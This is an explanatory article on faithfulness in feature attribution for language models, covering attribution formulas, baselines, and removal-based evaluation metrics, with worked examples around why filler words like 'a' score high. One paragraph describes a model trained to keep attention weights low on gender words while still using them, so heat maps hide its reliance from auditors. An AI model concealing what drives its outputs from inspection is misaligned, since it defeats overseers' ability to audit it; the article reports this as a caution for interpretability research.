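# Why explanations of text models highlight unimportant words: faithfulness in feature attribution

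## What is a feature attribution, and when does a word get too much credit?

A feature attribution explains one output of a model by giving each word or token of a text a score for how much it contributed. Developers and auditors use attributions to check which words a prediction depended on, and software usually shows the scores as shading over the text, with darker shading for higher scores. The shading often makes sense, as when a model labels a film review as positive and "wonderful" is shaded dark. But sometimes the darkest shading is on "a", "the" or a comma. These are filler words, meaning tokens such as articles, prepositions and punctuation marks that people expect to carry little information for the task.

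*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), a study of how to test such explanations, starts with a case of this kind. A language model labels the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive. Scores based on the model's attention weights highlight "gorgeous" and "seductive", while scores based on gradients highlight "a" and "movie". The pattern also appeared in practice with Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, where gradient scores ranked "a" highest for this phrase and for "tender, heartfelt drama" and "fast, funny, enjoyable". The gradient explanation may well be wrong, as most readers would conclude, but the highlighting alone cannot establish that. To see why, it helps to know what the model computes and what each kind of score measures.

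### From a sentence to a probability

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model looks up a vector of numbers for each token, its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. BERT, a Google model from 2018 that many attribution studies use, has twelve of them in its standard size. The central operation in each layer is attention, which replaces every vector with a weighted average of transformed versions of all the vectors in the text:

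$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, g(x_j)$$

The numbers $a_{ij}$ are the attention weights. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "movie" also contains information from "gorgeous", "witty" and everything else in the phrase.

BERT places a special classification token at the start of every input and computes its answer from the final vector at that position. A last step turns that vector into one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

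$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

With a generative model such as Llama, the experimenter instead puts the review in a prompt, asks for its sentiment, and looks at the model's probability for each possible answer as the next word.

In Basu and Chakraborty's version of the example, the probability of "positive" is 0.78 for the whole phrase and 0.50 for an empty input. The five words together raise the probability by 0.28, and several of the methods below amount to rules for splitting that rise among them. The amount to split depends on which output is used. With two classes, a probability of 0.78 corresponds to a difference of about 1.27 between the logits. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library for explaining language models. The library uses logits by default because the softmax makes each class's probability depend on the logits of all the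 classes, so a word can raise the probability of "joy" merely by lowering the logit for "anger". It also reports scores for whole words by default, since word fragments are hard to interpret.

### Six ways to score a word

Here $f(x)$ is the output to explain, $d$ is the number of words in the text $x$, and $\phi_i$ is the score of word $i$.

Leave-one-out is the simplest method:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

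The score of "witty" is how much the model's output falls when we remove "witty" and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Image researchers usually call this procedure occlusion.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes many different subsets of words, runs the model on each shortened text and fits a linear model to the results:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_z \pi_x(z)\Big(f(x_z) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i\Big)^2 + \Omega(\phi)$$

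Here $z$ is a list of ones and zeros marking which words remain, $x_z$ is the text with only those words, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to versions close to the original, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the explanation simple. A word's score is how much its presence adds to the output of the linear model that best approximates the original model near this text.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players:

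$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all the words and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present. The formula gives the average change in the output when word $i$ is added, taken over every order in which the words can be added one at a time. The five words of the example have 120 orders. In a fifth of them, "a" is added last, and the change is exactly its leave-one-out score. In another fifth, it is added first, with no other word present.

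Shapley proved that this is the only rule meeting four conditions: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal scores, a player who never changes anything gets zero, and a player's score in two games added together is the sum of their scores in each. Exact scores take much more computation as a text gets longer, because the number of subsets doubles with every extra word. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) put the practical limit for exact values at around 20 features. SHAP, the best-known software for computing these scores, therefore estimates them from a sample of subsets.

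Gradient methods avoid removing anything. The gradient of the output with respect to a word's embedding measures how fast the output would move if that embedding changed very slightly. On its own this captures responsiveness, which differs from contribution. In a linear model with terms $w_i x_i$, the gradient is $w_i$, while the term contributes $w_i x_i$ to the output. Gradient times input corrects for this:

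$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A word's score is the dot product of its vector and the output's gradient with respect to that vector, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the vector. One backward pass through the network gives the scores of all the words. The score can understate a word's contribution where the function is flat. If "gorgeous" has already pushed the output close to its maximum, a tiny change to its vector barely changes the output, so its gradient is near zero despite its large contribution.

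Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with flat regions by starting from a reference input $x'$ and collecting gradients all the way to the real one:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

A word's score is its share of the change in output along a straight line from the reference to the text. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, just as Shapley values add up to the difference in output between the full text and no text. Leave-one-out and gradient-times-input scores need not add up to either difference.

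Attention weights, finally, are already there once the model has run. One common recipe averages them over the $L$ layers and the $H$ attention heads, which are parallel sets of weights within a layer:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{(l,h)}_{c\,i}$$

The score is the average weight on word $i$ at position $c$, where the model computes its answer. Other versions use a single layer. The formula doesn't include the output $f$, so the score doesn't show what the model would have done with a different word. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, calls a second problem information mixing. A weight in a late layer applies to a vector that already contains information from much of the sentence, but the heat map assigns that weight to only the word that started in that position.

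### What stands in for a missing word

Leave-one-out, LIME and the Shapley value all require the model's output for a text in which some words are absent. Language models have no setting for "absent", so the analyst has to choose a stand-in, called the baseline. The analyst can delete the word and close the gap, or replace it with a mask token or a word sampled from other texts. Integrated gradients also needs a baseline as its starting point $x'$, and for text this is usually a row of all-zero embeddings. Attention weights don't need a baseline. Gradient times input has one built in, because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, it is a one-step approximation of integrated gradients starting from zero.

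The choice of baseline can change which features get credit. Sarpong and Commey show this with a model that multiplies two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature a score of one half. With (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second feature 1, since only the second one changes between the baseline and the input. Both results are correct for their baselines. In text, comparing "gorgeous" with a gap measures something different from comparing it with "dull", so a score without a stated baseline is ambiguous.

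### Faithful or merely convincing

In the film example, rejecting the gradient scores because no sensible reader would point to "a" is a judgement about plausibility. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for a strict separation between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extremes. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful and would convince nobody. If one instead asked people which words they would rely on and presented their answer as the explanation of the model, it would be as plausible as an explanation can get but would contain no information about the model.

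Human approval cannot serve as a test of faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users could make good decisions by trusting the output only when the explanation looked sensible, even though every highlight was random. Basu and Chakraborty compared overlap with human-marked words against their own measure of faithfulness and found no detectable correlation in three models.

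An explanation is dangerous when it is both convincing and misleading. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to predict people's occupations while keeping its attention weights on "he" and "she" very low. The model still used the gender words, but anyone checking a heat map of its attention weights would have seen no cause for concern. An explanation full of filler words is less dangerous because it looks odd enough to make someone check.

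Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input where it fails. They suggest asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task and range of inputs, and whether that is good enough for the intended use.

### When a score is too high

A word is over-attributed when its score is larger than its real influence on the model. This definition is hard to apply because "real influence" depends on a comparison, as the multiplication example showed. Two methods can give "a" different scores and both be right about the quantity they compute. However, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, note that under any definition of attribution, an explanation is plainly bad if it highlights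 features the model ignores completely. The less the model uses a word, the harder it is to defend a high score for it.

Suppose a sentiment model's explanation gives its highest score to "the". Lyu and colleagues describe two possible reasons. The explanation method may be wrong, and the model actually relies on "great" and "awesome". Or the model may really use "the". If positive reviews in the training set happened to contain "the" more often, a model could become more accurate by using it. In that case the explanation is faithful and has revealed a defect in the model. A high score on a filler word is therefore a sign of over-attribution, but not proof of it. Both reasons can also be partly true, if the model relies on "the" a little and the method exaggerates how much.

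The most direct way to test whether "a" gets too much credit in the film phrase is to replace it with "the", "one" or "this" and see whether the output changes. If the probability stays near 0.78 each time, but drops when "dull" replaces "gorgeous", a top score for "a" overstates its role in this sentence. If the probability changes with the article, the model is using it. Substitution is a better test than deletion because deleting a word can leave a text unlike anything in the training data, and the output may shift for that reason alone. A leave-one-out score has the same problem, and deleting the word again can't check it, because the score already measures the effect of that deletion.

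A single substitution can also miss a word that matters. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that responds when either of two features is present. When both are present, removing one changes nothing, so the removed feature would wrongly appear useless. To conclude that the model ignores "the", one has to vary it together with other words and across many sentences.

The training data offers weaker evidence of whether a model uses a word. If "the" is equally common under both labels, the model is less likely to have learned to rely on it, though it might still use it in combination with something else. A strong association makes it more likely that the model learned the word, but doesn't show that the model uses it, because models pick up plenty of information they never use. Lyu and colleagues cite work showing that language models encode tense and number even when neither is relevant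 to the task.

The way to be certain which words a model uses is to build the answer into the data. Zhou and colleagues reassign a dataset's labels at random, so that the original words no longer predict them, and then plant a new signal. In the text version, every article becomes "the" under one label and "a" under the other. A model that reliably does better than chance on this data must be using the articles, so a high score on "the" is correct and a low one is an error. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) instead uses random labels with no planted signal, so no word should matter. Experiments like these show how far to trust a method, but finding out how an ordinary sentiment model used the words in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" requires testing that model on that sentence. Basu and Chakraborty did this for Llama and found that the words chosen by gradient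 scores preserved the prediction no better than any of the random selections they tried.

### Words that work together

All of this treats a word's influence as a single quantity belonging to that word. Jacovi and Goldberg list among the assumptions behind heat maps that the parts of a text contribute independently of one another, which is rarely true of language. "Not" and "bad" have an effect together that neither has alone, and a method that reports one number per word has to assign that joint effect to individual words, possibly to a filler word that took part in it.

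An interaction-free score leaves out a word's joint effects with other words, for example by measuring its effect when no other word is present. An interaction-aware score, such as leave-one-out or the Shapley value, includes some share of those joint effects. In the multiplication example with a baseline of zeros, each feature scores 0 when shown alone, 1 by leave-one-out and 1/2 by the Shapley value, and all three scores are calculated correctly.

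Authors label this distinction differently, which makes their claims easy to misread. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) distinguish pure effects, which exclude interactions; partial effects, such as the Shapley value, which include a share of them; and full effects, which include all of them. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) breaks scores down into "independent effects" and "interaction effects". Lyu and colleagues write that leave-one-out "cannot handle higher-order feature interactions", which is correct in that it never reports an interaction separately. It is still interaction-aware, because removing a word from the full text also removes its joint effects with the remaining words, so the score includes them.

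## How can anyone tell whether an attribution is faithful?

Nobody has a record of how much a trained model used each word, so there is usually no right answer to compare an attribution with. Researchers instead change the text and check whether the output changes as the attribution implies. If "gorgeous" drives a positive label, removing it should lower the model's confidence in that label, and removing "a" should not. Whether such a test would detect an attribution that gives "a" too much credit depends on how the test uses the attribution scores.

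### Removing the highlighted words

The two most common tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Let $f(x)$ be the model's probability for the class it predicted from the full text, and let $R$ be the words that an explanation picks out as important. Comprehensiveness is the drop in that probability when the tester removes $R$, and sufficiency is the drop when only $R$ remains:

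$$\text{Comp}(R) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R}) \qquad\qquad \text{Suff}(R) = f(x) - f(x_R)$$

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The second name is confusing because a low sufficiency score means that the highlighted words do suffice. DeYoung and colleagues offered both measures as simple starting points and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question, but researchers still use them. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), for example, uses them to study how pruning attention layers affects a model's explanations.

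An attribution gives every word a score, so the tester has to decide how many of the top words to remove. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, averages over a whole sequence of removals:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big[f(x) - f\big(x_{\setminus\{r_1,\dots,r_i\}}\big)\Big]$$

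Here $d$ is the number of words and $r_1, r_2, \dots$ is the order of removal. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which starting from the highest-scored word gives comprehensiveness and starting from the lowest gives sufficiency.

Suppose a model gives the phrase "a truly wonderful film" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and an explanation ranks the words, from most to least important, as "wonderful", "truly", "film", "a".

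| Words removed | Highest score first | Probability | Drop | Lowest score first | Probability | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a truly film | 0.60 | 0.30 | truly wonderful film | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 2 | a film | 0.54 | 0.36 | truly wonderful | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 3 | a | 0.50 | 0.40 | wonderful | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 4 | (nothing) | 0.50 | 0.40 | (nothing) | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Averaging the drops gives a comprehensiveness of 0.365 and a sufficiency of 0.12. Using only the top word would give 0.30 and 0.06.

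Suppose also that this model ignores "a" whatever other words are present. An explanation that put "a" first and kept the other three words in the same order would score worse on both tests, with comprehensiveness falling to 0.265 and sufficiency rising to 0.22. So these tests can detect a filler word at the top of the ranking.

### Same order, same result

The scores themselves appear nowhere in these formulas. They only determine the order of removal. Compare two explanations of the same phrase:

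| | wonderful | truly | film | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Explanation B | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Explanation B gives more than a sixth of the total credit to "a", a word that the model ignores, and a heat map would shade it more than half as dark as "wonderful". Both explanations still get the same two scores, 0.365 and 0.12, because they rank the words identically. Removal tests of this kind detect over-attribution only when it moves a filler word above another word in the ranking.

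Checking that the scores add up doesn't help either. Both rows sum to 0.40, the difference between the model's outputs for the full phrase and an empty text. Sarpong and Commey note that some evaluations treat this sum as a test of faithfulness, although methods designed to produce it pass automatically.

We can tell the two explanations apart by removing one word at a time and comparing each drop in probability with the word's score. If removing "truly" alone leaves a probability of 0.86, the four drops are 0.30, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.00. Under explanation B, removing "a" should lower the probability by 0.07, but the probability doesn't change.

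Two published tests make this kind of comparison. One, which Chan and colleagues include in their study, correlates the scores with the effects of removing each word alone. Explanation A gets a correlation of almost 1 and explanation B gets 0.70. However, adding the same amount to every word's score leaves a correlation unchanged, so it would miss a method that inflated every word equally. The other test, infidelity, measures the squared gap between the predicted and actual change:

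$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i - \big[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

$S$ is a randomly chosen set of words to remove. When $S$ contains one word, A's average squared error is 0.00015 and B's is about 0.012, about 80 times as large.

Most tests ignore the values of the scores. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write eight tests in a common form, and only infidelity and one correlation test use those values. They also prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Tests disagree in practice too. Chan and colleagues compared four explanations for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's came last on sufficiency but first on a test that counts how many top words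 must be deleted to change the label. The leave-one-out explanation came first on sufficiency and last on the deletion test.

Removing words one at a time can also mislead, as when a model outputs 1 if either of two features is present. With both present, removing one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 1. Edin and colleagues point out that no pair of scores can match every removal, because each score would have to be 0 and the two would have to sum to 1. The Shapley value gives each feature one half, so a tester who removed only one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that both scores are too high.

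Shanklin and colleagues conclude that an attribution has no single fixed interpretation. It could be a prediction of how the output changes when each word is removed, a ranking of the words, or a way to pick out a few important ones, and the right test depends on which of these the user relies on. For filler words, at least, varying the word together with others is a valid test under all of these interpretations. If the output never changes, as in the made-up example, a high score for the word is unjustified.

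### Why a good score for one model may be poor for another

Even when AOPC is used to test rankings, the score depends partly on the model being explained. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models of four inputs whose exact contributions are known. The contributions are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model, and 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. A perfect explanation gets a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mostly on one input. The best possible comprehensiveness also depends on how inputs interact. It was 0.6 for a model built from "or" rules and 0.925 for a similar one built from "and" rules.

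Their repair is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal could produce for that model and text, and to rescale:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Twelve words have about 479 million possible orders, so an exhaustive search is practical only for short texts. For longer ones, the method builds orders one step at a time and keeps only the best few at each step. Keeping five was enough on most datasets. Models trained to classify news articles by topic needed a thousand, perhaps because some words there matter only in combination.

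On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 is nearly perfect for the first and mediocre for the second. Normalising the scores often changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the ranking of methods within a model. For sufficiency on long Yelp reviews, the rank correlation between raw and normalised results was 0.47 when comparing models and 0.97 when comparing methods.

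Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared raw scores across models, and the conclusions of those comparisons now look doubtful. The same concern applies to any comparison of a model with a pruned version of itself. But normalisation changes little when checking whether one model's explanation gives "a" too much importance, because the result still depends only on how the explanation ranks the words.

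### Masking words in proportion to their scores

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to make the test account for the sizes of the scores. They set random elements of each word's embedding to zero instead of deleting whole words. In their soft version of sufficiency, each element is kept with a probability equal to the word's score, so high-scored words stay mostly intact. In soft comprehensiveness, the probability of keeping an element is one minus the score.

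Zhao and Aletras compared the tests by counting how often each one rated a real attribution above random scores. Replacing deletion with soft masking raised the share from 39% to 53% for comprehensiveness and from 35% to 46% for sufficiency, where chance would give about 50%. Chan and colleagues, who introduced this way of judging tests, had reported 77% and 74% for ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency with BERT. Part of the gap may come from ties, which count against a test. Zhao and Aletras treat any rise in confidence as no change, which makes ties more likely.

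Soft masking also has a bias that matters for filler words. When a method's scores are higher on average, more of the text is kept, which improves its soft sufficiency. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured this effect with Llama on film reviews. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while four gradient-based methods kept around 20. The random scores got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, where higher is better, and the four methods got at most 0.089. A method could therefore improve its result by giving higher scores to every article and comma.

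Their correction raises each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each explanation so that the average chance of keeping a word equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} s_i^{\,\alpha} = \pi$$

Every method then keeps the same expected number of words, and the tester repeats the comparison for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95. This does distinguish the two explanations of "a truly wonderful film". At $\pi = 0.5$, explanation A keeps "wonderful" 83% of the time and never keeps "a". Explanation B keeps "wonderful" 53% of the time and "a" 45% of the time, so it drops the decisive word far more often.

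With the correction, random scores had the worst average soft sufficiency for both models in the study. They still beat at least two established methods on soft comprehensiveness with each model. Real attributions did better than random ones only when $\pi$ was above about one half. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models need a lot of context to do the task at all, or whether the attribution methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

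### Keeping the edited text natural

Deleting "wonderful" from "a truly wonderful film" leaves "a truly film", and a model may become less confident because the text is broken rather than because the word is gone. Such a text is out of distribution, meaning unlike those the model saw in training. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often removal tests produce these texts. They counted a text as out of distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For the general instruction-following version of Google's Gemma-2b, with a leave-one-out method choosing the words, 33% of texts were out of distribution after deletion and 93% after replacement with a mask token. For a copy of Gemma fine-tuned on the task, hardly any were.

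They propose having a second language model rewrite the important words instead. The procedure is:

1. An attribution method ranks the words, and the tester masks the top 10%.
2. The editor model fills the gaps, aiming for fluent text with a different label.
3. If the first model's answer doesn't change, the tester masks another 10%, up to half the text.

An attribution is more faithful when the editor needs fewer words. With the general version of Gemma, between 1% and 11% of the edited texts were out of distribution, depending on the editor. The rankings of attribution methods were also similar across the three editors, whereas those from deletion, masking and other replacements agreed poorly with one another.

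The differences between methods were modest. On short film reviews with the fine-tuned model, choosing words by the size of the gradient worked best. The editor then had to change about 34% of the words, compared with about 45% when words were chosen at random. Integrated gradients and SHAP did no better than random choice. With the general model on news articles, no method consistently beat random choice.

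This test measures something slightly different from deletion. An editor can fill the gap left by "a" with "hardly a", which could reverse the label even if the original "a" had no effect. A successful edit therefore shows that the position could matter, and a filler word might seem important because of what replaced it. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also worry that the editor may flip labels by exploiting shortcuts in the model.

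Another way to deal with unnatural text is to train the model on it. The best-known version, ROAR, removes the top features from the whole dataset, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy falls. Many popular methods looked no better than chance on this test. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, trace part of that result to features with negative scores. These features count against the predicted class, so they rank last and stay in the data, but they can still hold plenty of information about the task, and the retrained model learns to use it. Keeping the top features instead avoids much of this problem, and fine-tuning only the model's last layer makes the test about a hundred times faster. However, both changes still test a retrained model, while an auditor usually wants to know about the model in use.

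### Comparing the chosen words with random ones

None of this settles how large a drop has to be before it counts as evidence. Removing a fifth of a text may well hurt a prediction whichever words go. ICE, the framework that Basu and Chakraborty developed, compares each explanation with random selections from the same text. It keeps the top 20% of tokens, removes or replaces the rest, and computes how much of the prediction survives:

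$$\text{NSR} = \frac{f(x_R) - f(\emptyset)}{f(x) - f(\emptyset)}$$

Here $f(\emptyset)$ is the output for an empty input. In the film example, the full phrase raises the probability by 0.28, from 0.50 to 0.78. Keeping only "gorgeous seductive" gives 0.72, so the two words preserve 0.22 of that rise, or 79%. The tester then repeats this with 50 random sets of the same size. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60% and anti-faithful if it is below 50%.

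They run the test with two operators, or ways of removing the other words. Deletion drops them, while retrieval infill replaces them with words from elsewhere in the dataset, excluding any on a list of words that point to a label. In the example, infill produces "gorgeous a seductive an", the probability falls to 0.61, and the win rate drops to 68%.

The main experiment covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, four English datasets and two kinds of score, attention and gradient. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations were anti-faithful. Fourteen of the 18 used gradient scores, which often gave the highest rank to function words at the start of the sentence. On four short phrases where this happened, the win rate was 0% with both operators.

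"Anti-faithful" makes the overall result sound worse than it is. Half of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, which is close to what random choices would get, and ties count as losses. Gradient scores varied widely. Their win rate reached 97% for Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, but fell below 50% for five of the seven models on short film reviews. The size of the gradient had done best on such reviews in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's test of a fine-tuned Gemma, so a method's record with one model and one test is a poor guide to how it will do with another.

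The choice of operator mattered too. In 5 of 28 comparisons using attention scores, switching from deletion to infill moved the result across 55%, the authors' threshold for positive evidence. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, from 86% to 43%. For Qwen 2.5 on the same dataset, both operators gave about 77%, differing by less than a point. On long film reviews, infill usually gave the higher win rate, probably because deleting four fifths of a long review leaves so little of it intact. The authors recommend reporting both results and treating the gap as uncertainty.

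A separate experiment compared win rates with raw comprehensiveness on the written reasoning steps of larger models, rather than on words. The two measures disagreed in 44% of cases, and in nearly all of these, raw comprehensiveness was the favourable one. Removing random steps often produced equally large drops.

ICE detects when a filler word displaces a useful one from the top fifth of the ranking. Like the older tests, it doesn't use the scores, so it would miss a filler word that gets too much credit but ranks lower.

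### When the method and the test both delete words

A deletion test gives an advantage to methods that themselves delete words. If the tester removes only the top-scored word, no method can beat leave-one-out, because its top word is the one whose removal lowers the output most. Leave-one-out also has an infidelity of zero when the tester removes one word at a time, because its scores equal the measured drops. Neither result shows that leave-one-out describes the model well, since it would still give two important features a score of zero in the "either feature" model.

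LIME and SHAP have a weaker form of the same advantage, because they fit their scores to the model's outputs on texts with missing words. These are the two methods that *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* evaluates with comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Gradient methods never use texts with missing words, so a lower result for them could mean that they are less faithful or only that they measure something else.

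The search used to compute normalised AOPC is an extreme example of this. If someone presented the best order it found as an explanation, it would get a perfect normalised comprehensiveness of 1, but the order might score well because of how the model reacts to broken sentences. Cai and colleagues cite work by Wang and Wang, who optimised directly for a removal test and got sequences that maximised the change in output without reflecting how the model behaves.

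One remedy is to test a method with a different operation from the one it used. For example, a method that deletes words could be tested by replacing them instead. Cai and colleagues object that this introduces its own bias, because a score has meaning only relative to its baseline.

That objection is strong for content words but much weaker for a filler word that the model supposedly ignores. Deleting "a", masking it and replacing it with "the" should all leave the output nearly unchanged. If only deletion changes the output, the cause is more likely to be the damaged sentence than the article itself. Experiments with planted signals avoid the circularity because the experimenter knows in advance which words matter.

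### Agreement between methods

Several attribution methods may produce the same score because they do nearly the same calculation. For a linear model, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SHAP all reduce to one formula if they share a baseline, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm that the score is faithful.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether agreement between methods indicates faithfulness in a less trivial case. They scored internal features of GPT-2 Small instead of words. To get these features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as many separate features with only a few active at a time. They trained a small nonlinear classifier to predict the sentiment of film reviews from 116 of the features, and scored those features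 with the three methods. Then they increased each feature's activity inside GPT-2 and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

The rank correlations among the three methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were at most 0.28. Their correlations with the direction of the effects, meaning whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or towards "awful", were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

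The researchers also edited sentences so they knew what had changed the sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP scores ranked an affected feature above an unaffected one 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, SHAP scores did so 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

The study covers only one small model, one layer and one task. Its scores also explain the small classifier, while its interventions measure GPT-2 itself. This was deliberate, to test whether the features matter to the language model, but even a perfect explanation of the classifier could correlate poorly with the interventions' effects if GPT-2 uses the features differently. So the low correlations don't show that SHAP explained the classifier badly, and they don't provide an error rate for word scores. They do show that methods can agree closely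 on a ranking that is a poor guide to what drives the language model. If three related methods all highlight "a", they may be making the same mistake.

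## Is the method or the model to blame when filler words score high?

Filler words also score high in explanations of models built for practical work. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied 13 attribution methods to models that process letters, receipts, forms and reports. For one model, LayoutLMv3, they took the highest-scoring 1% of words in each document and counted which words appeared most often. Stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") dominated the counts on all five datasets they examined.

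Saifullah and colleagues explain high-scoring stop words differently depending on the task. When a model labels the items on a receipt or finds the answer to a question, stop words often appear next to the target and may help the model locate it. When a model sorts whole documents into types, stop words should be of little use, and the researchers suspect they score high mainly because they are so common.

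Stop words may score high simply because they are common, and in that case neither the method nor the model is at fault. Suppose half the words in a document are stop words, and each is only half as likely as a content word to reach the top 1% of scores. Stop words would still fill a third of the top places, far more than any single content word. The charts add to the effect by grouping stop words under one label while listing content words individually. Showing that explanations favour stop words requires comparing their share of the top places with their share of the text.

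LayoutLMv3 also receives each word's position in the text and on the page, and a word's total score adds the scores for these inputs to the score for the word itself. A high total for "the" may mean that its position mattered, rather than the word.

### One model, six rankings

In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) compared six methods on a single model, which removes one source of variation. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the sentence pairs of e-SNLI and explained its answers for 9,842 test pairs. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, and integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input. For each pair, they kept the four highest-scored tokens, about as many as human annotators had marked.

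Punctuation made up roughly 10% of the top four tokens under gradient times input and both versions of integrated gradients, but not under the other three methods. Kamp and colleagues blame the methods. In nearly every pair, both sentences end in full stops whatever the label, so the model is very unlikely to be using full stops to predict the label.

The 10% is only slightly above chance. A pair has about 24 tokens on average, so its two full stops make up about 8% of the text, and someone picking four tokens at random would choose punctuation almost as often. These methods may not favor punctuation in particular and may simply rank tokens poorly. Another result in the same study fits this explanation. Under one rule for deciding how many tokens to keep, the tokens selected by gradient times input and by plain integrated gradients matched other methods' selections about as well as they matched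 selections from a random shuffle of their own scores. Under a rule that ignored negative scores, however, agreement was higher than with the shuffle for every method.

The sharpest contrast came from two-word phrases such as "the ships". In 1,951 of them, the plain gradient ranked the noun in the top four. In 899 of those, gradient times input ranked the article in the top four. Both methods explained the same model on the same words, so the model can't account for the difference. The choice of formula alone can therefore shift credit from a noun to its article. This doesn't prove that the article scores are wrong, because the two formulas measure different things.

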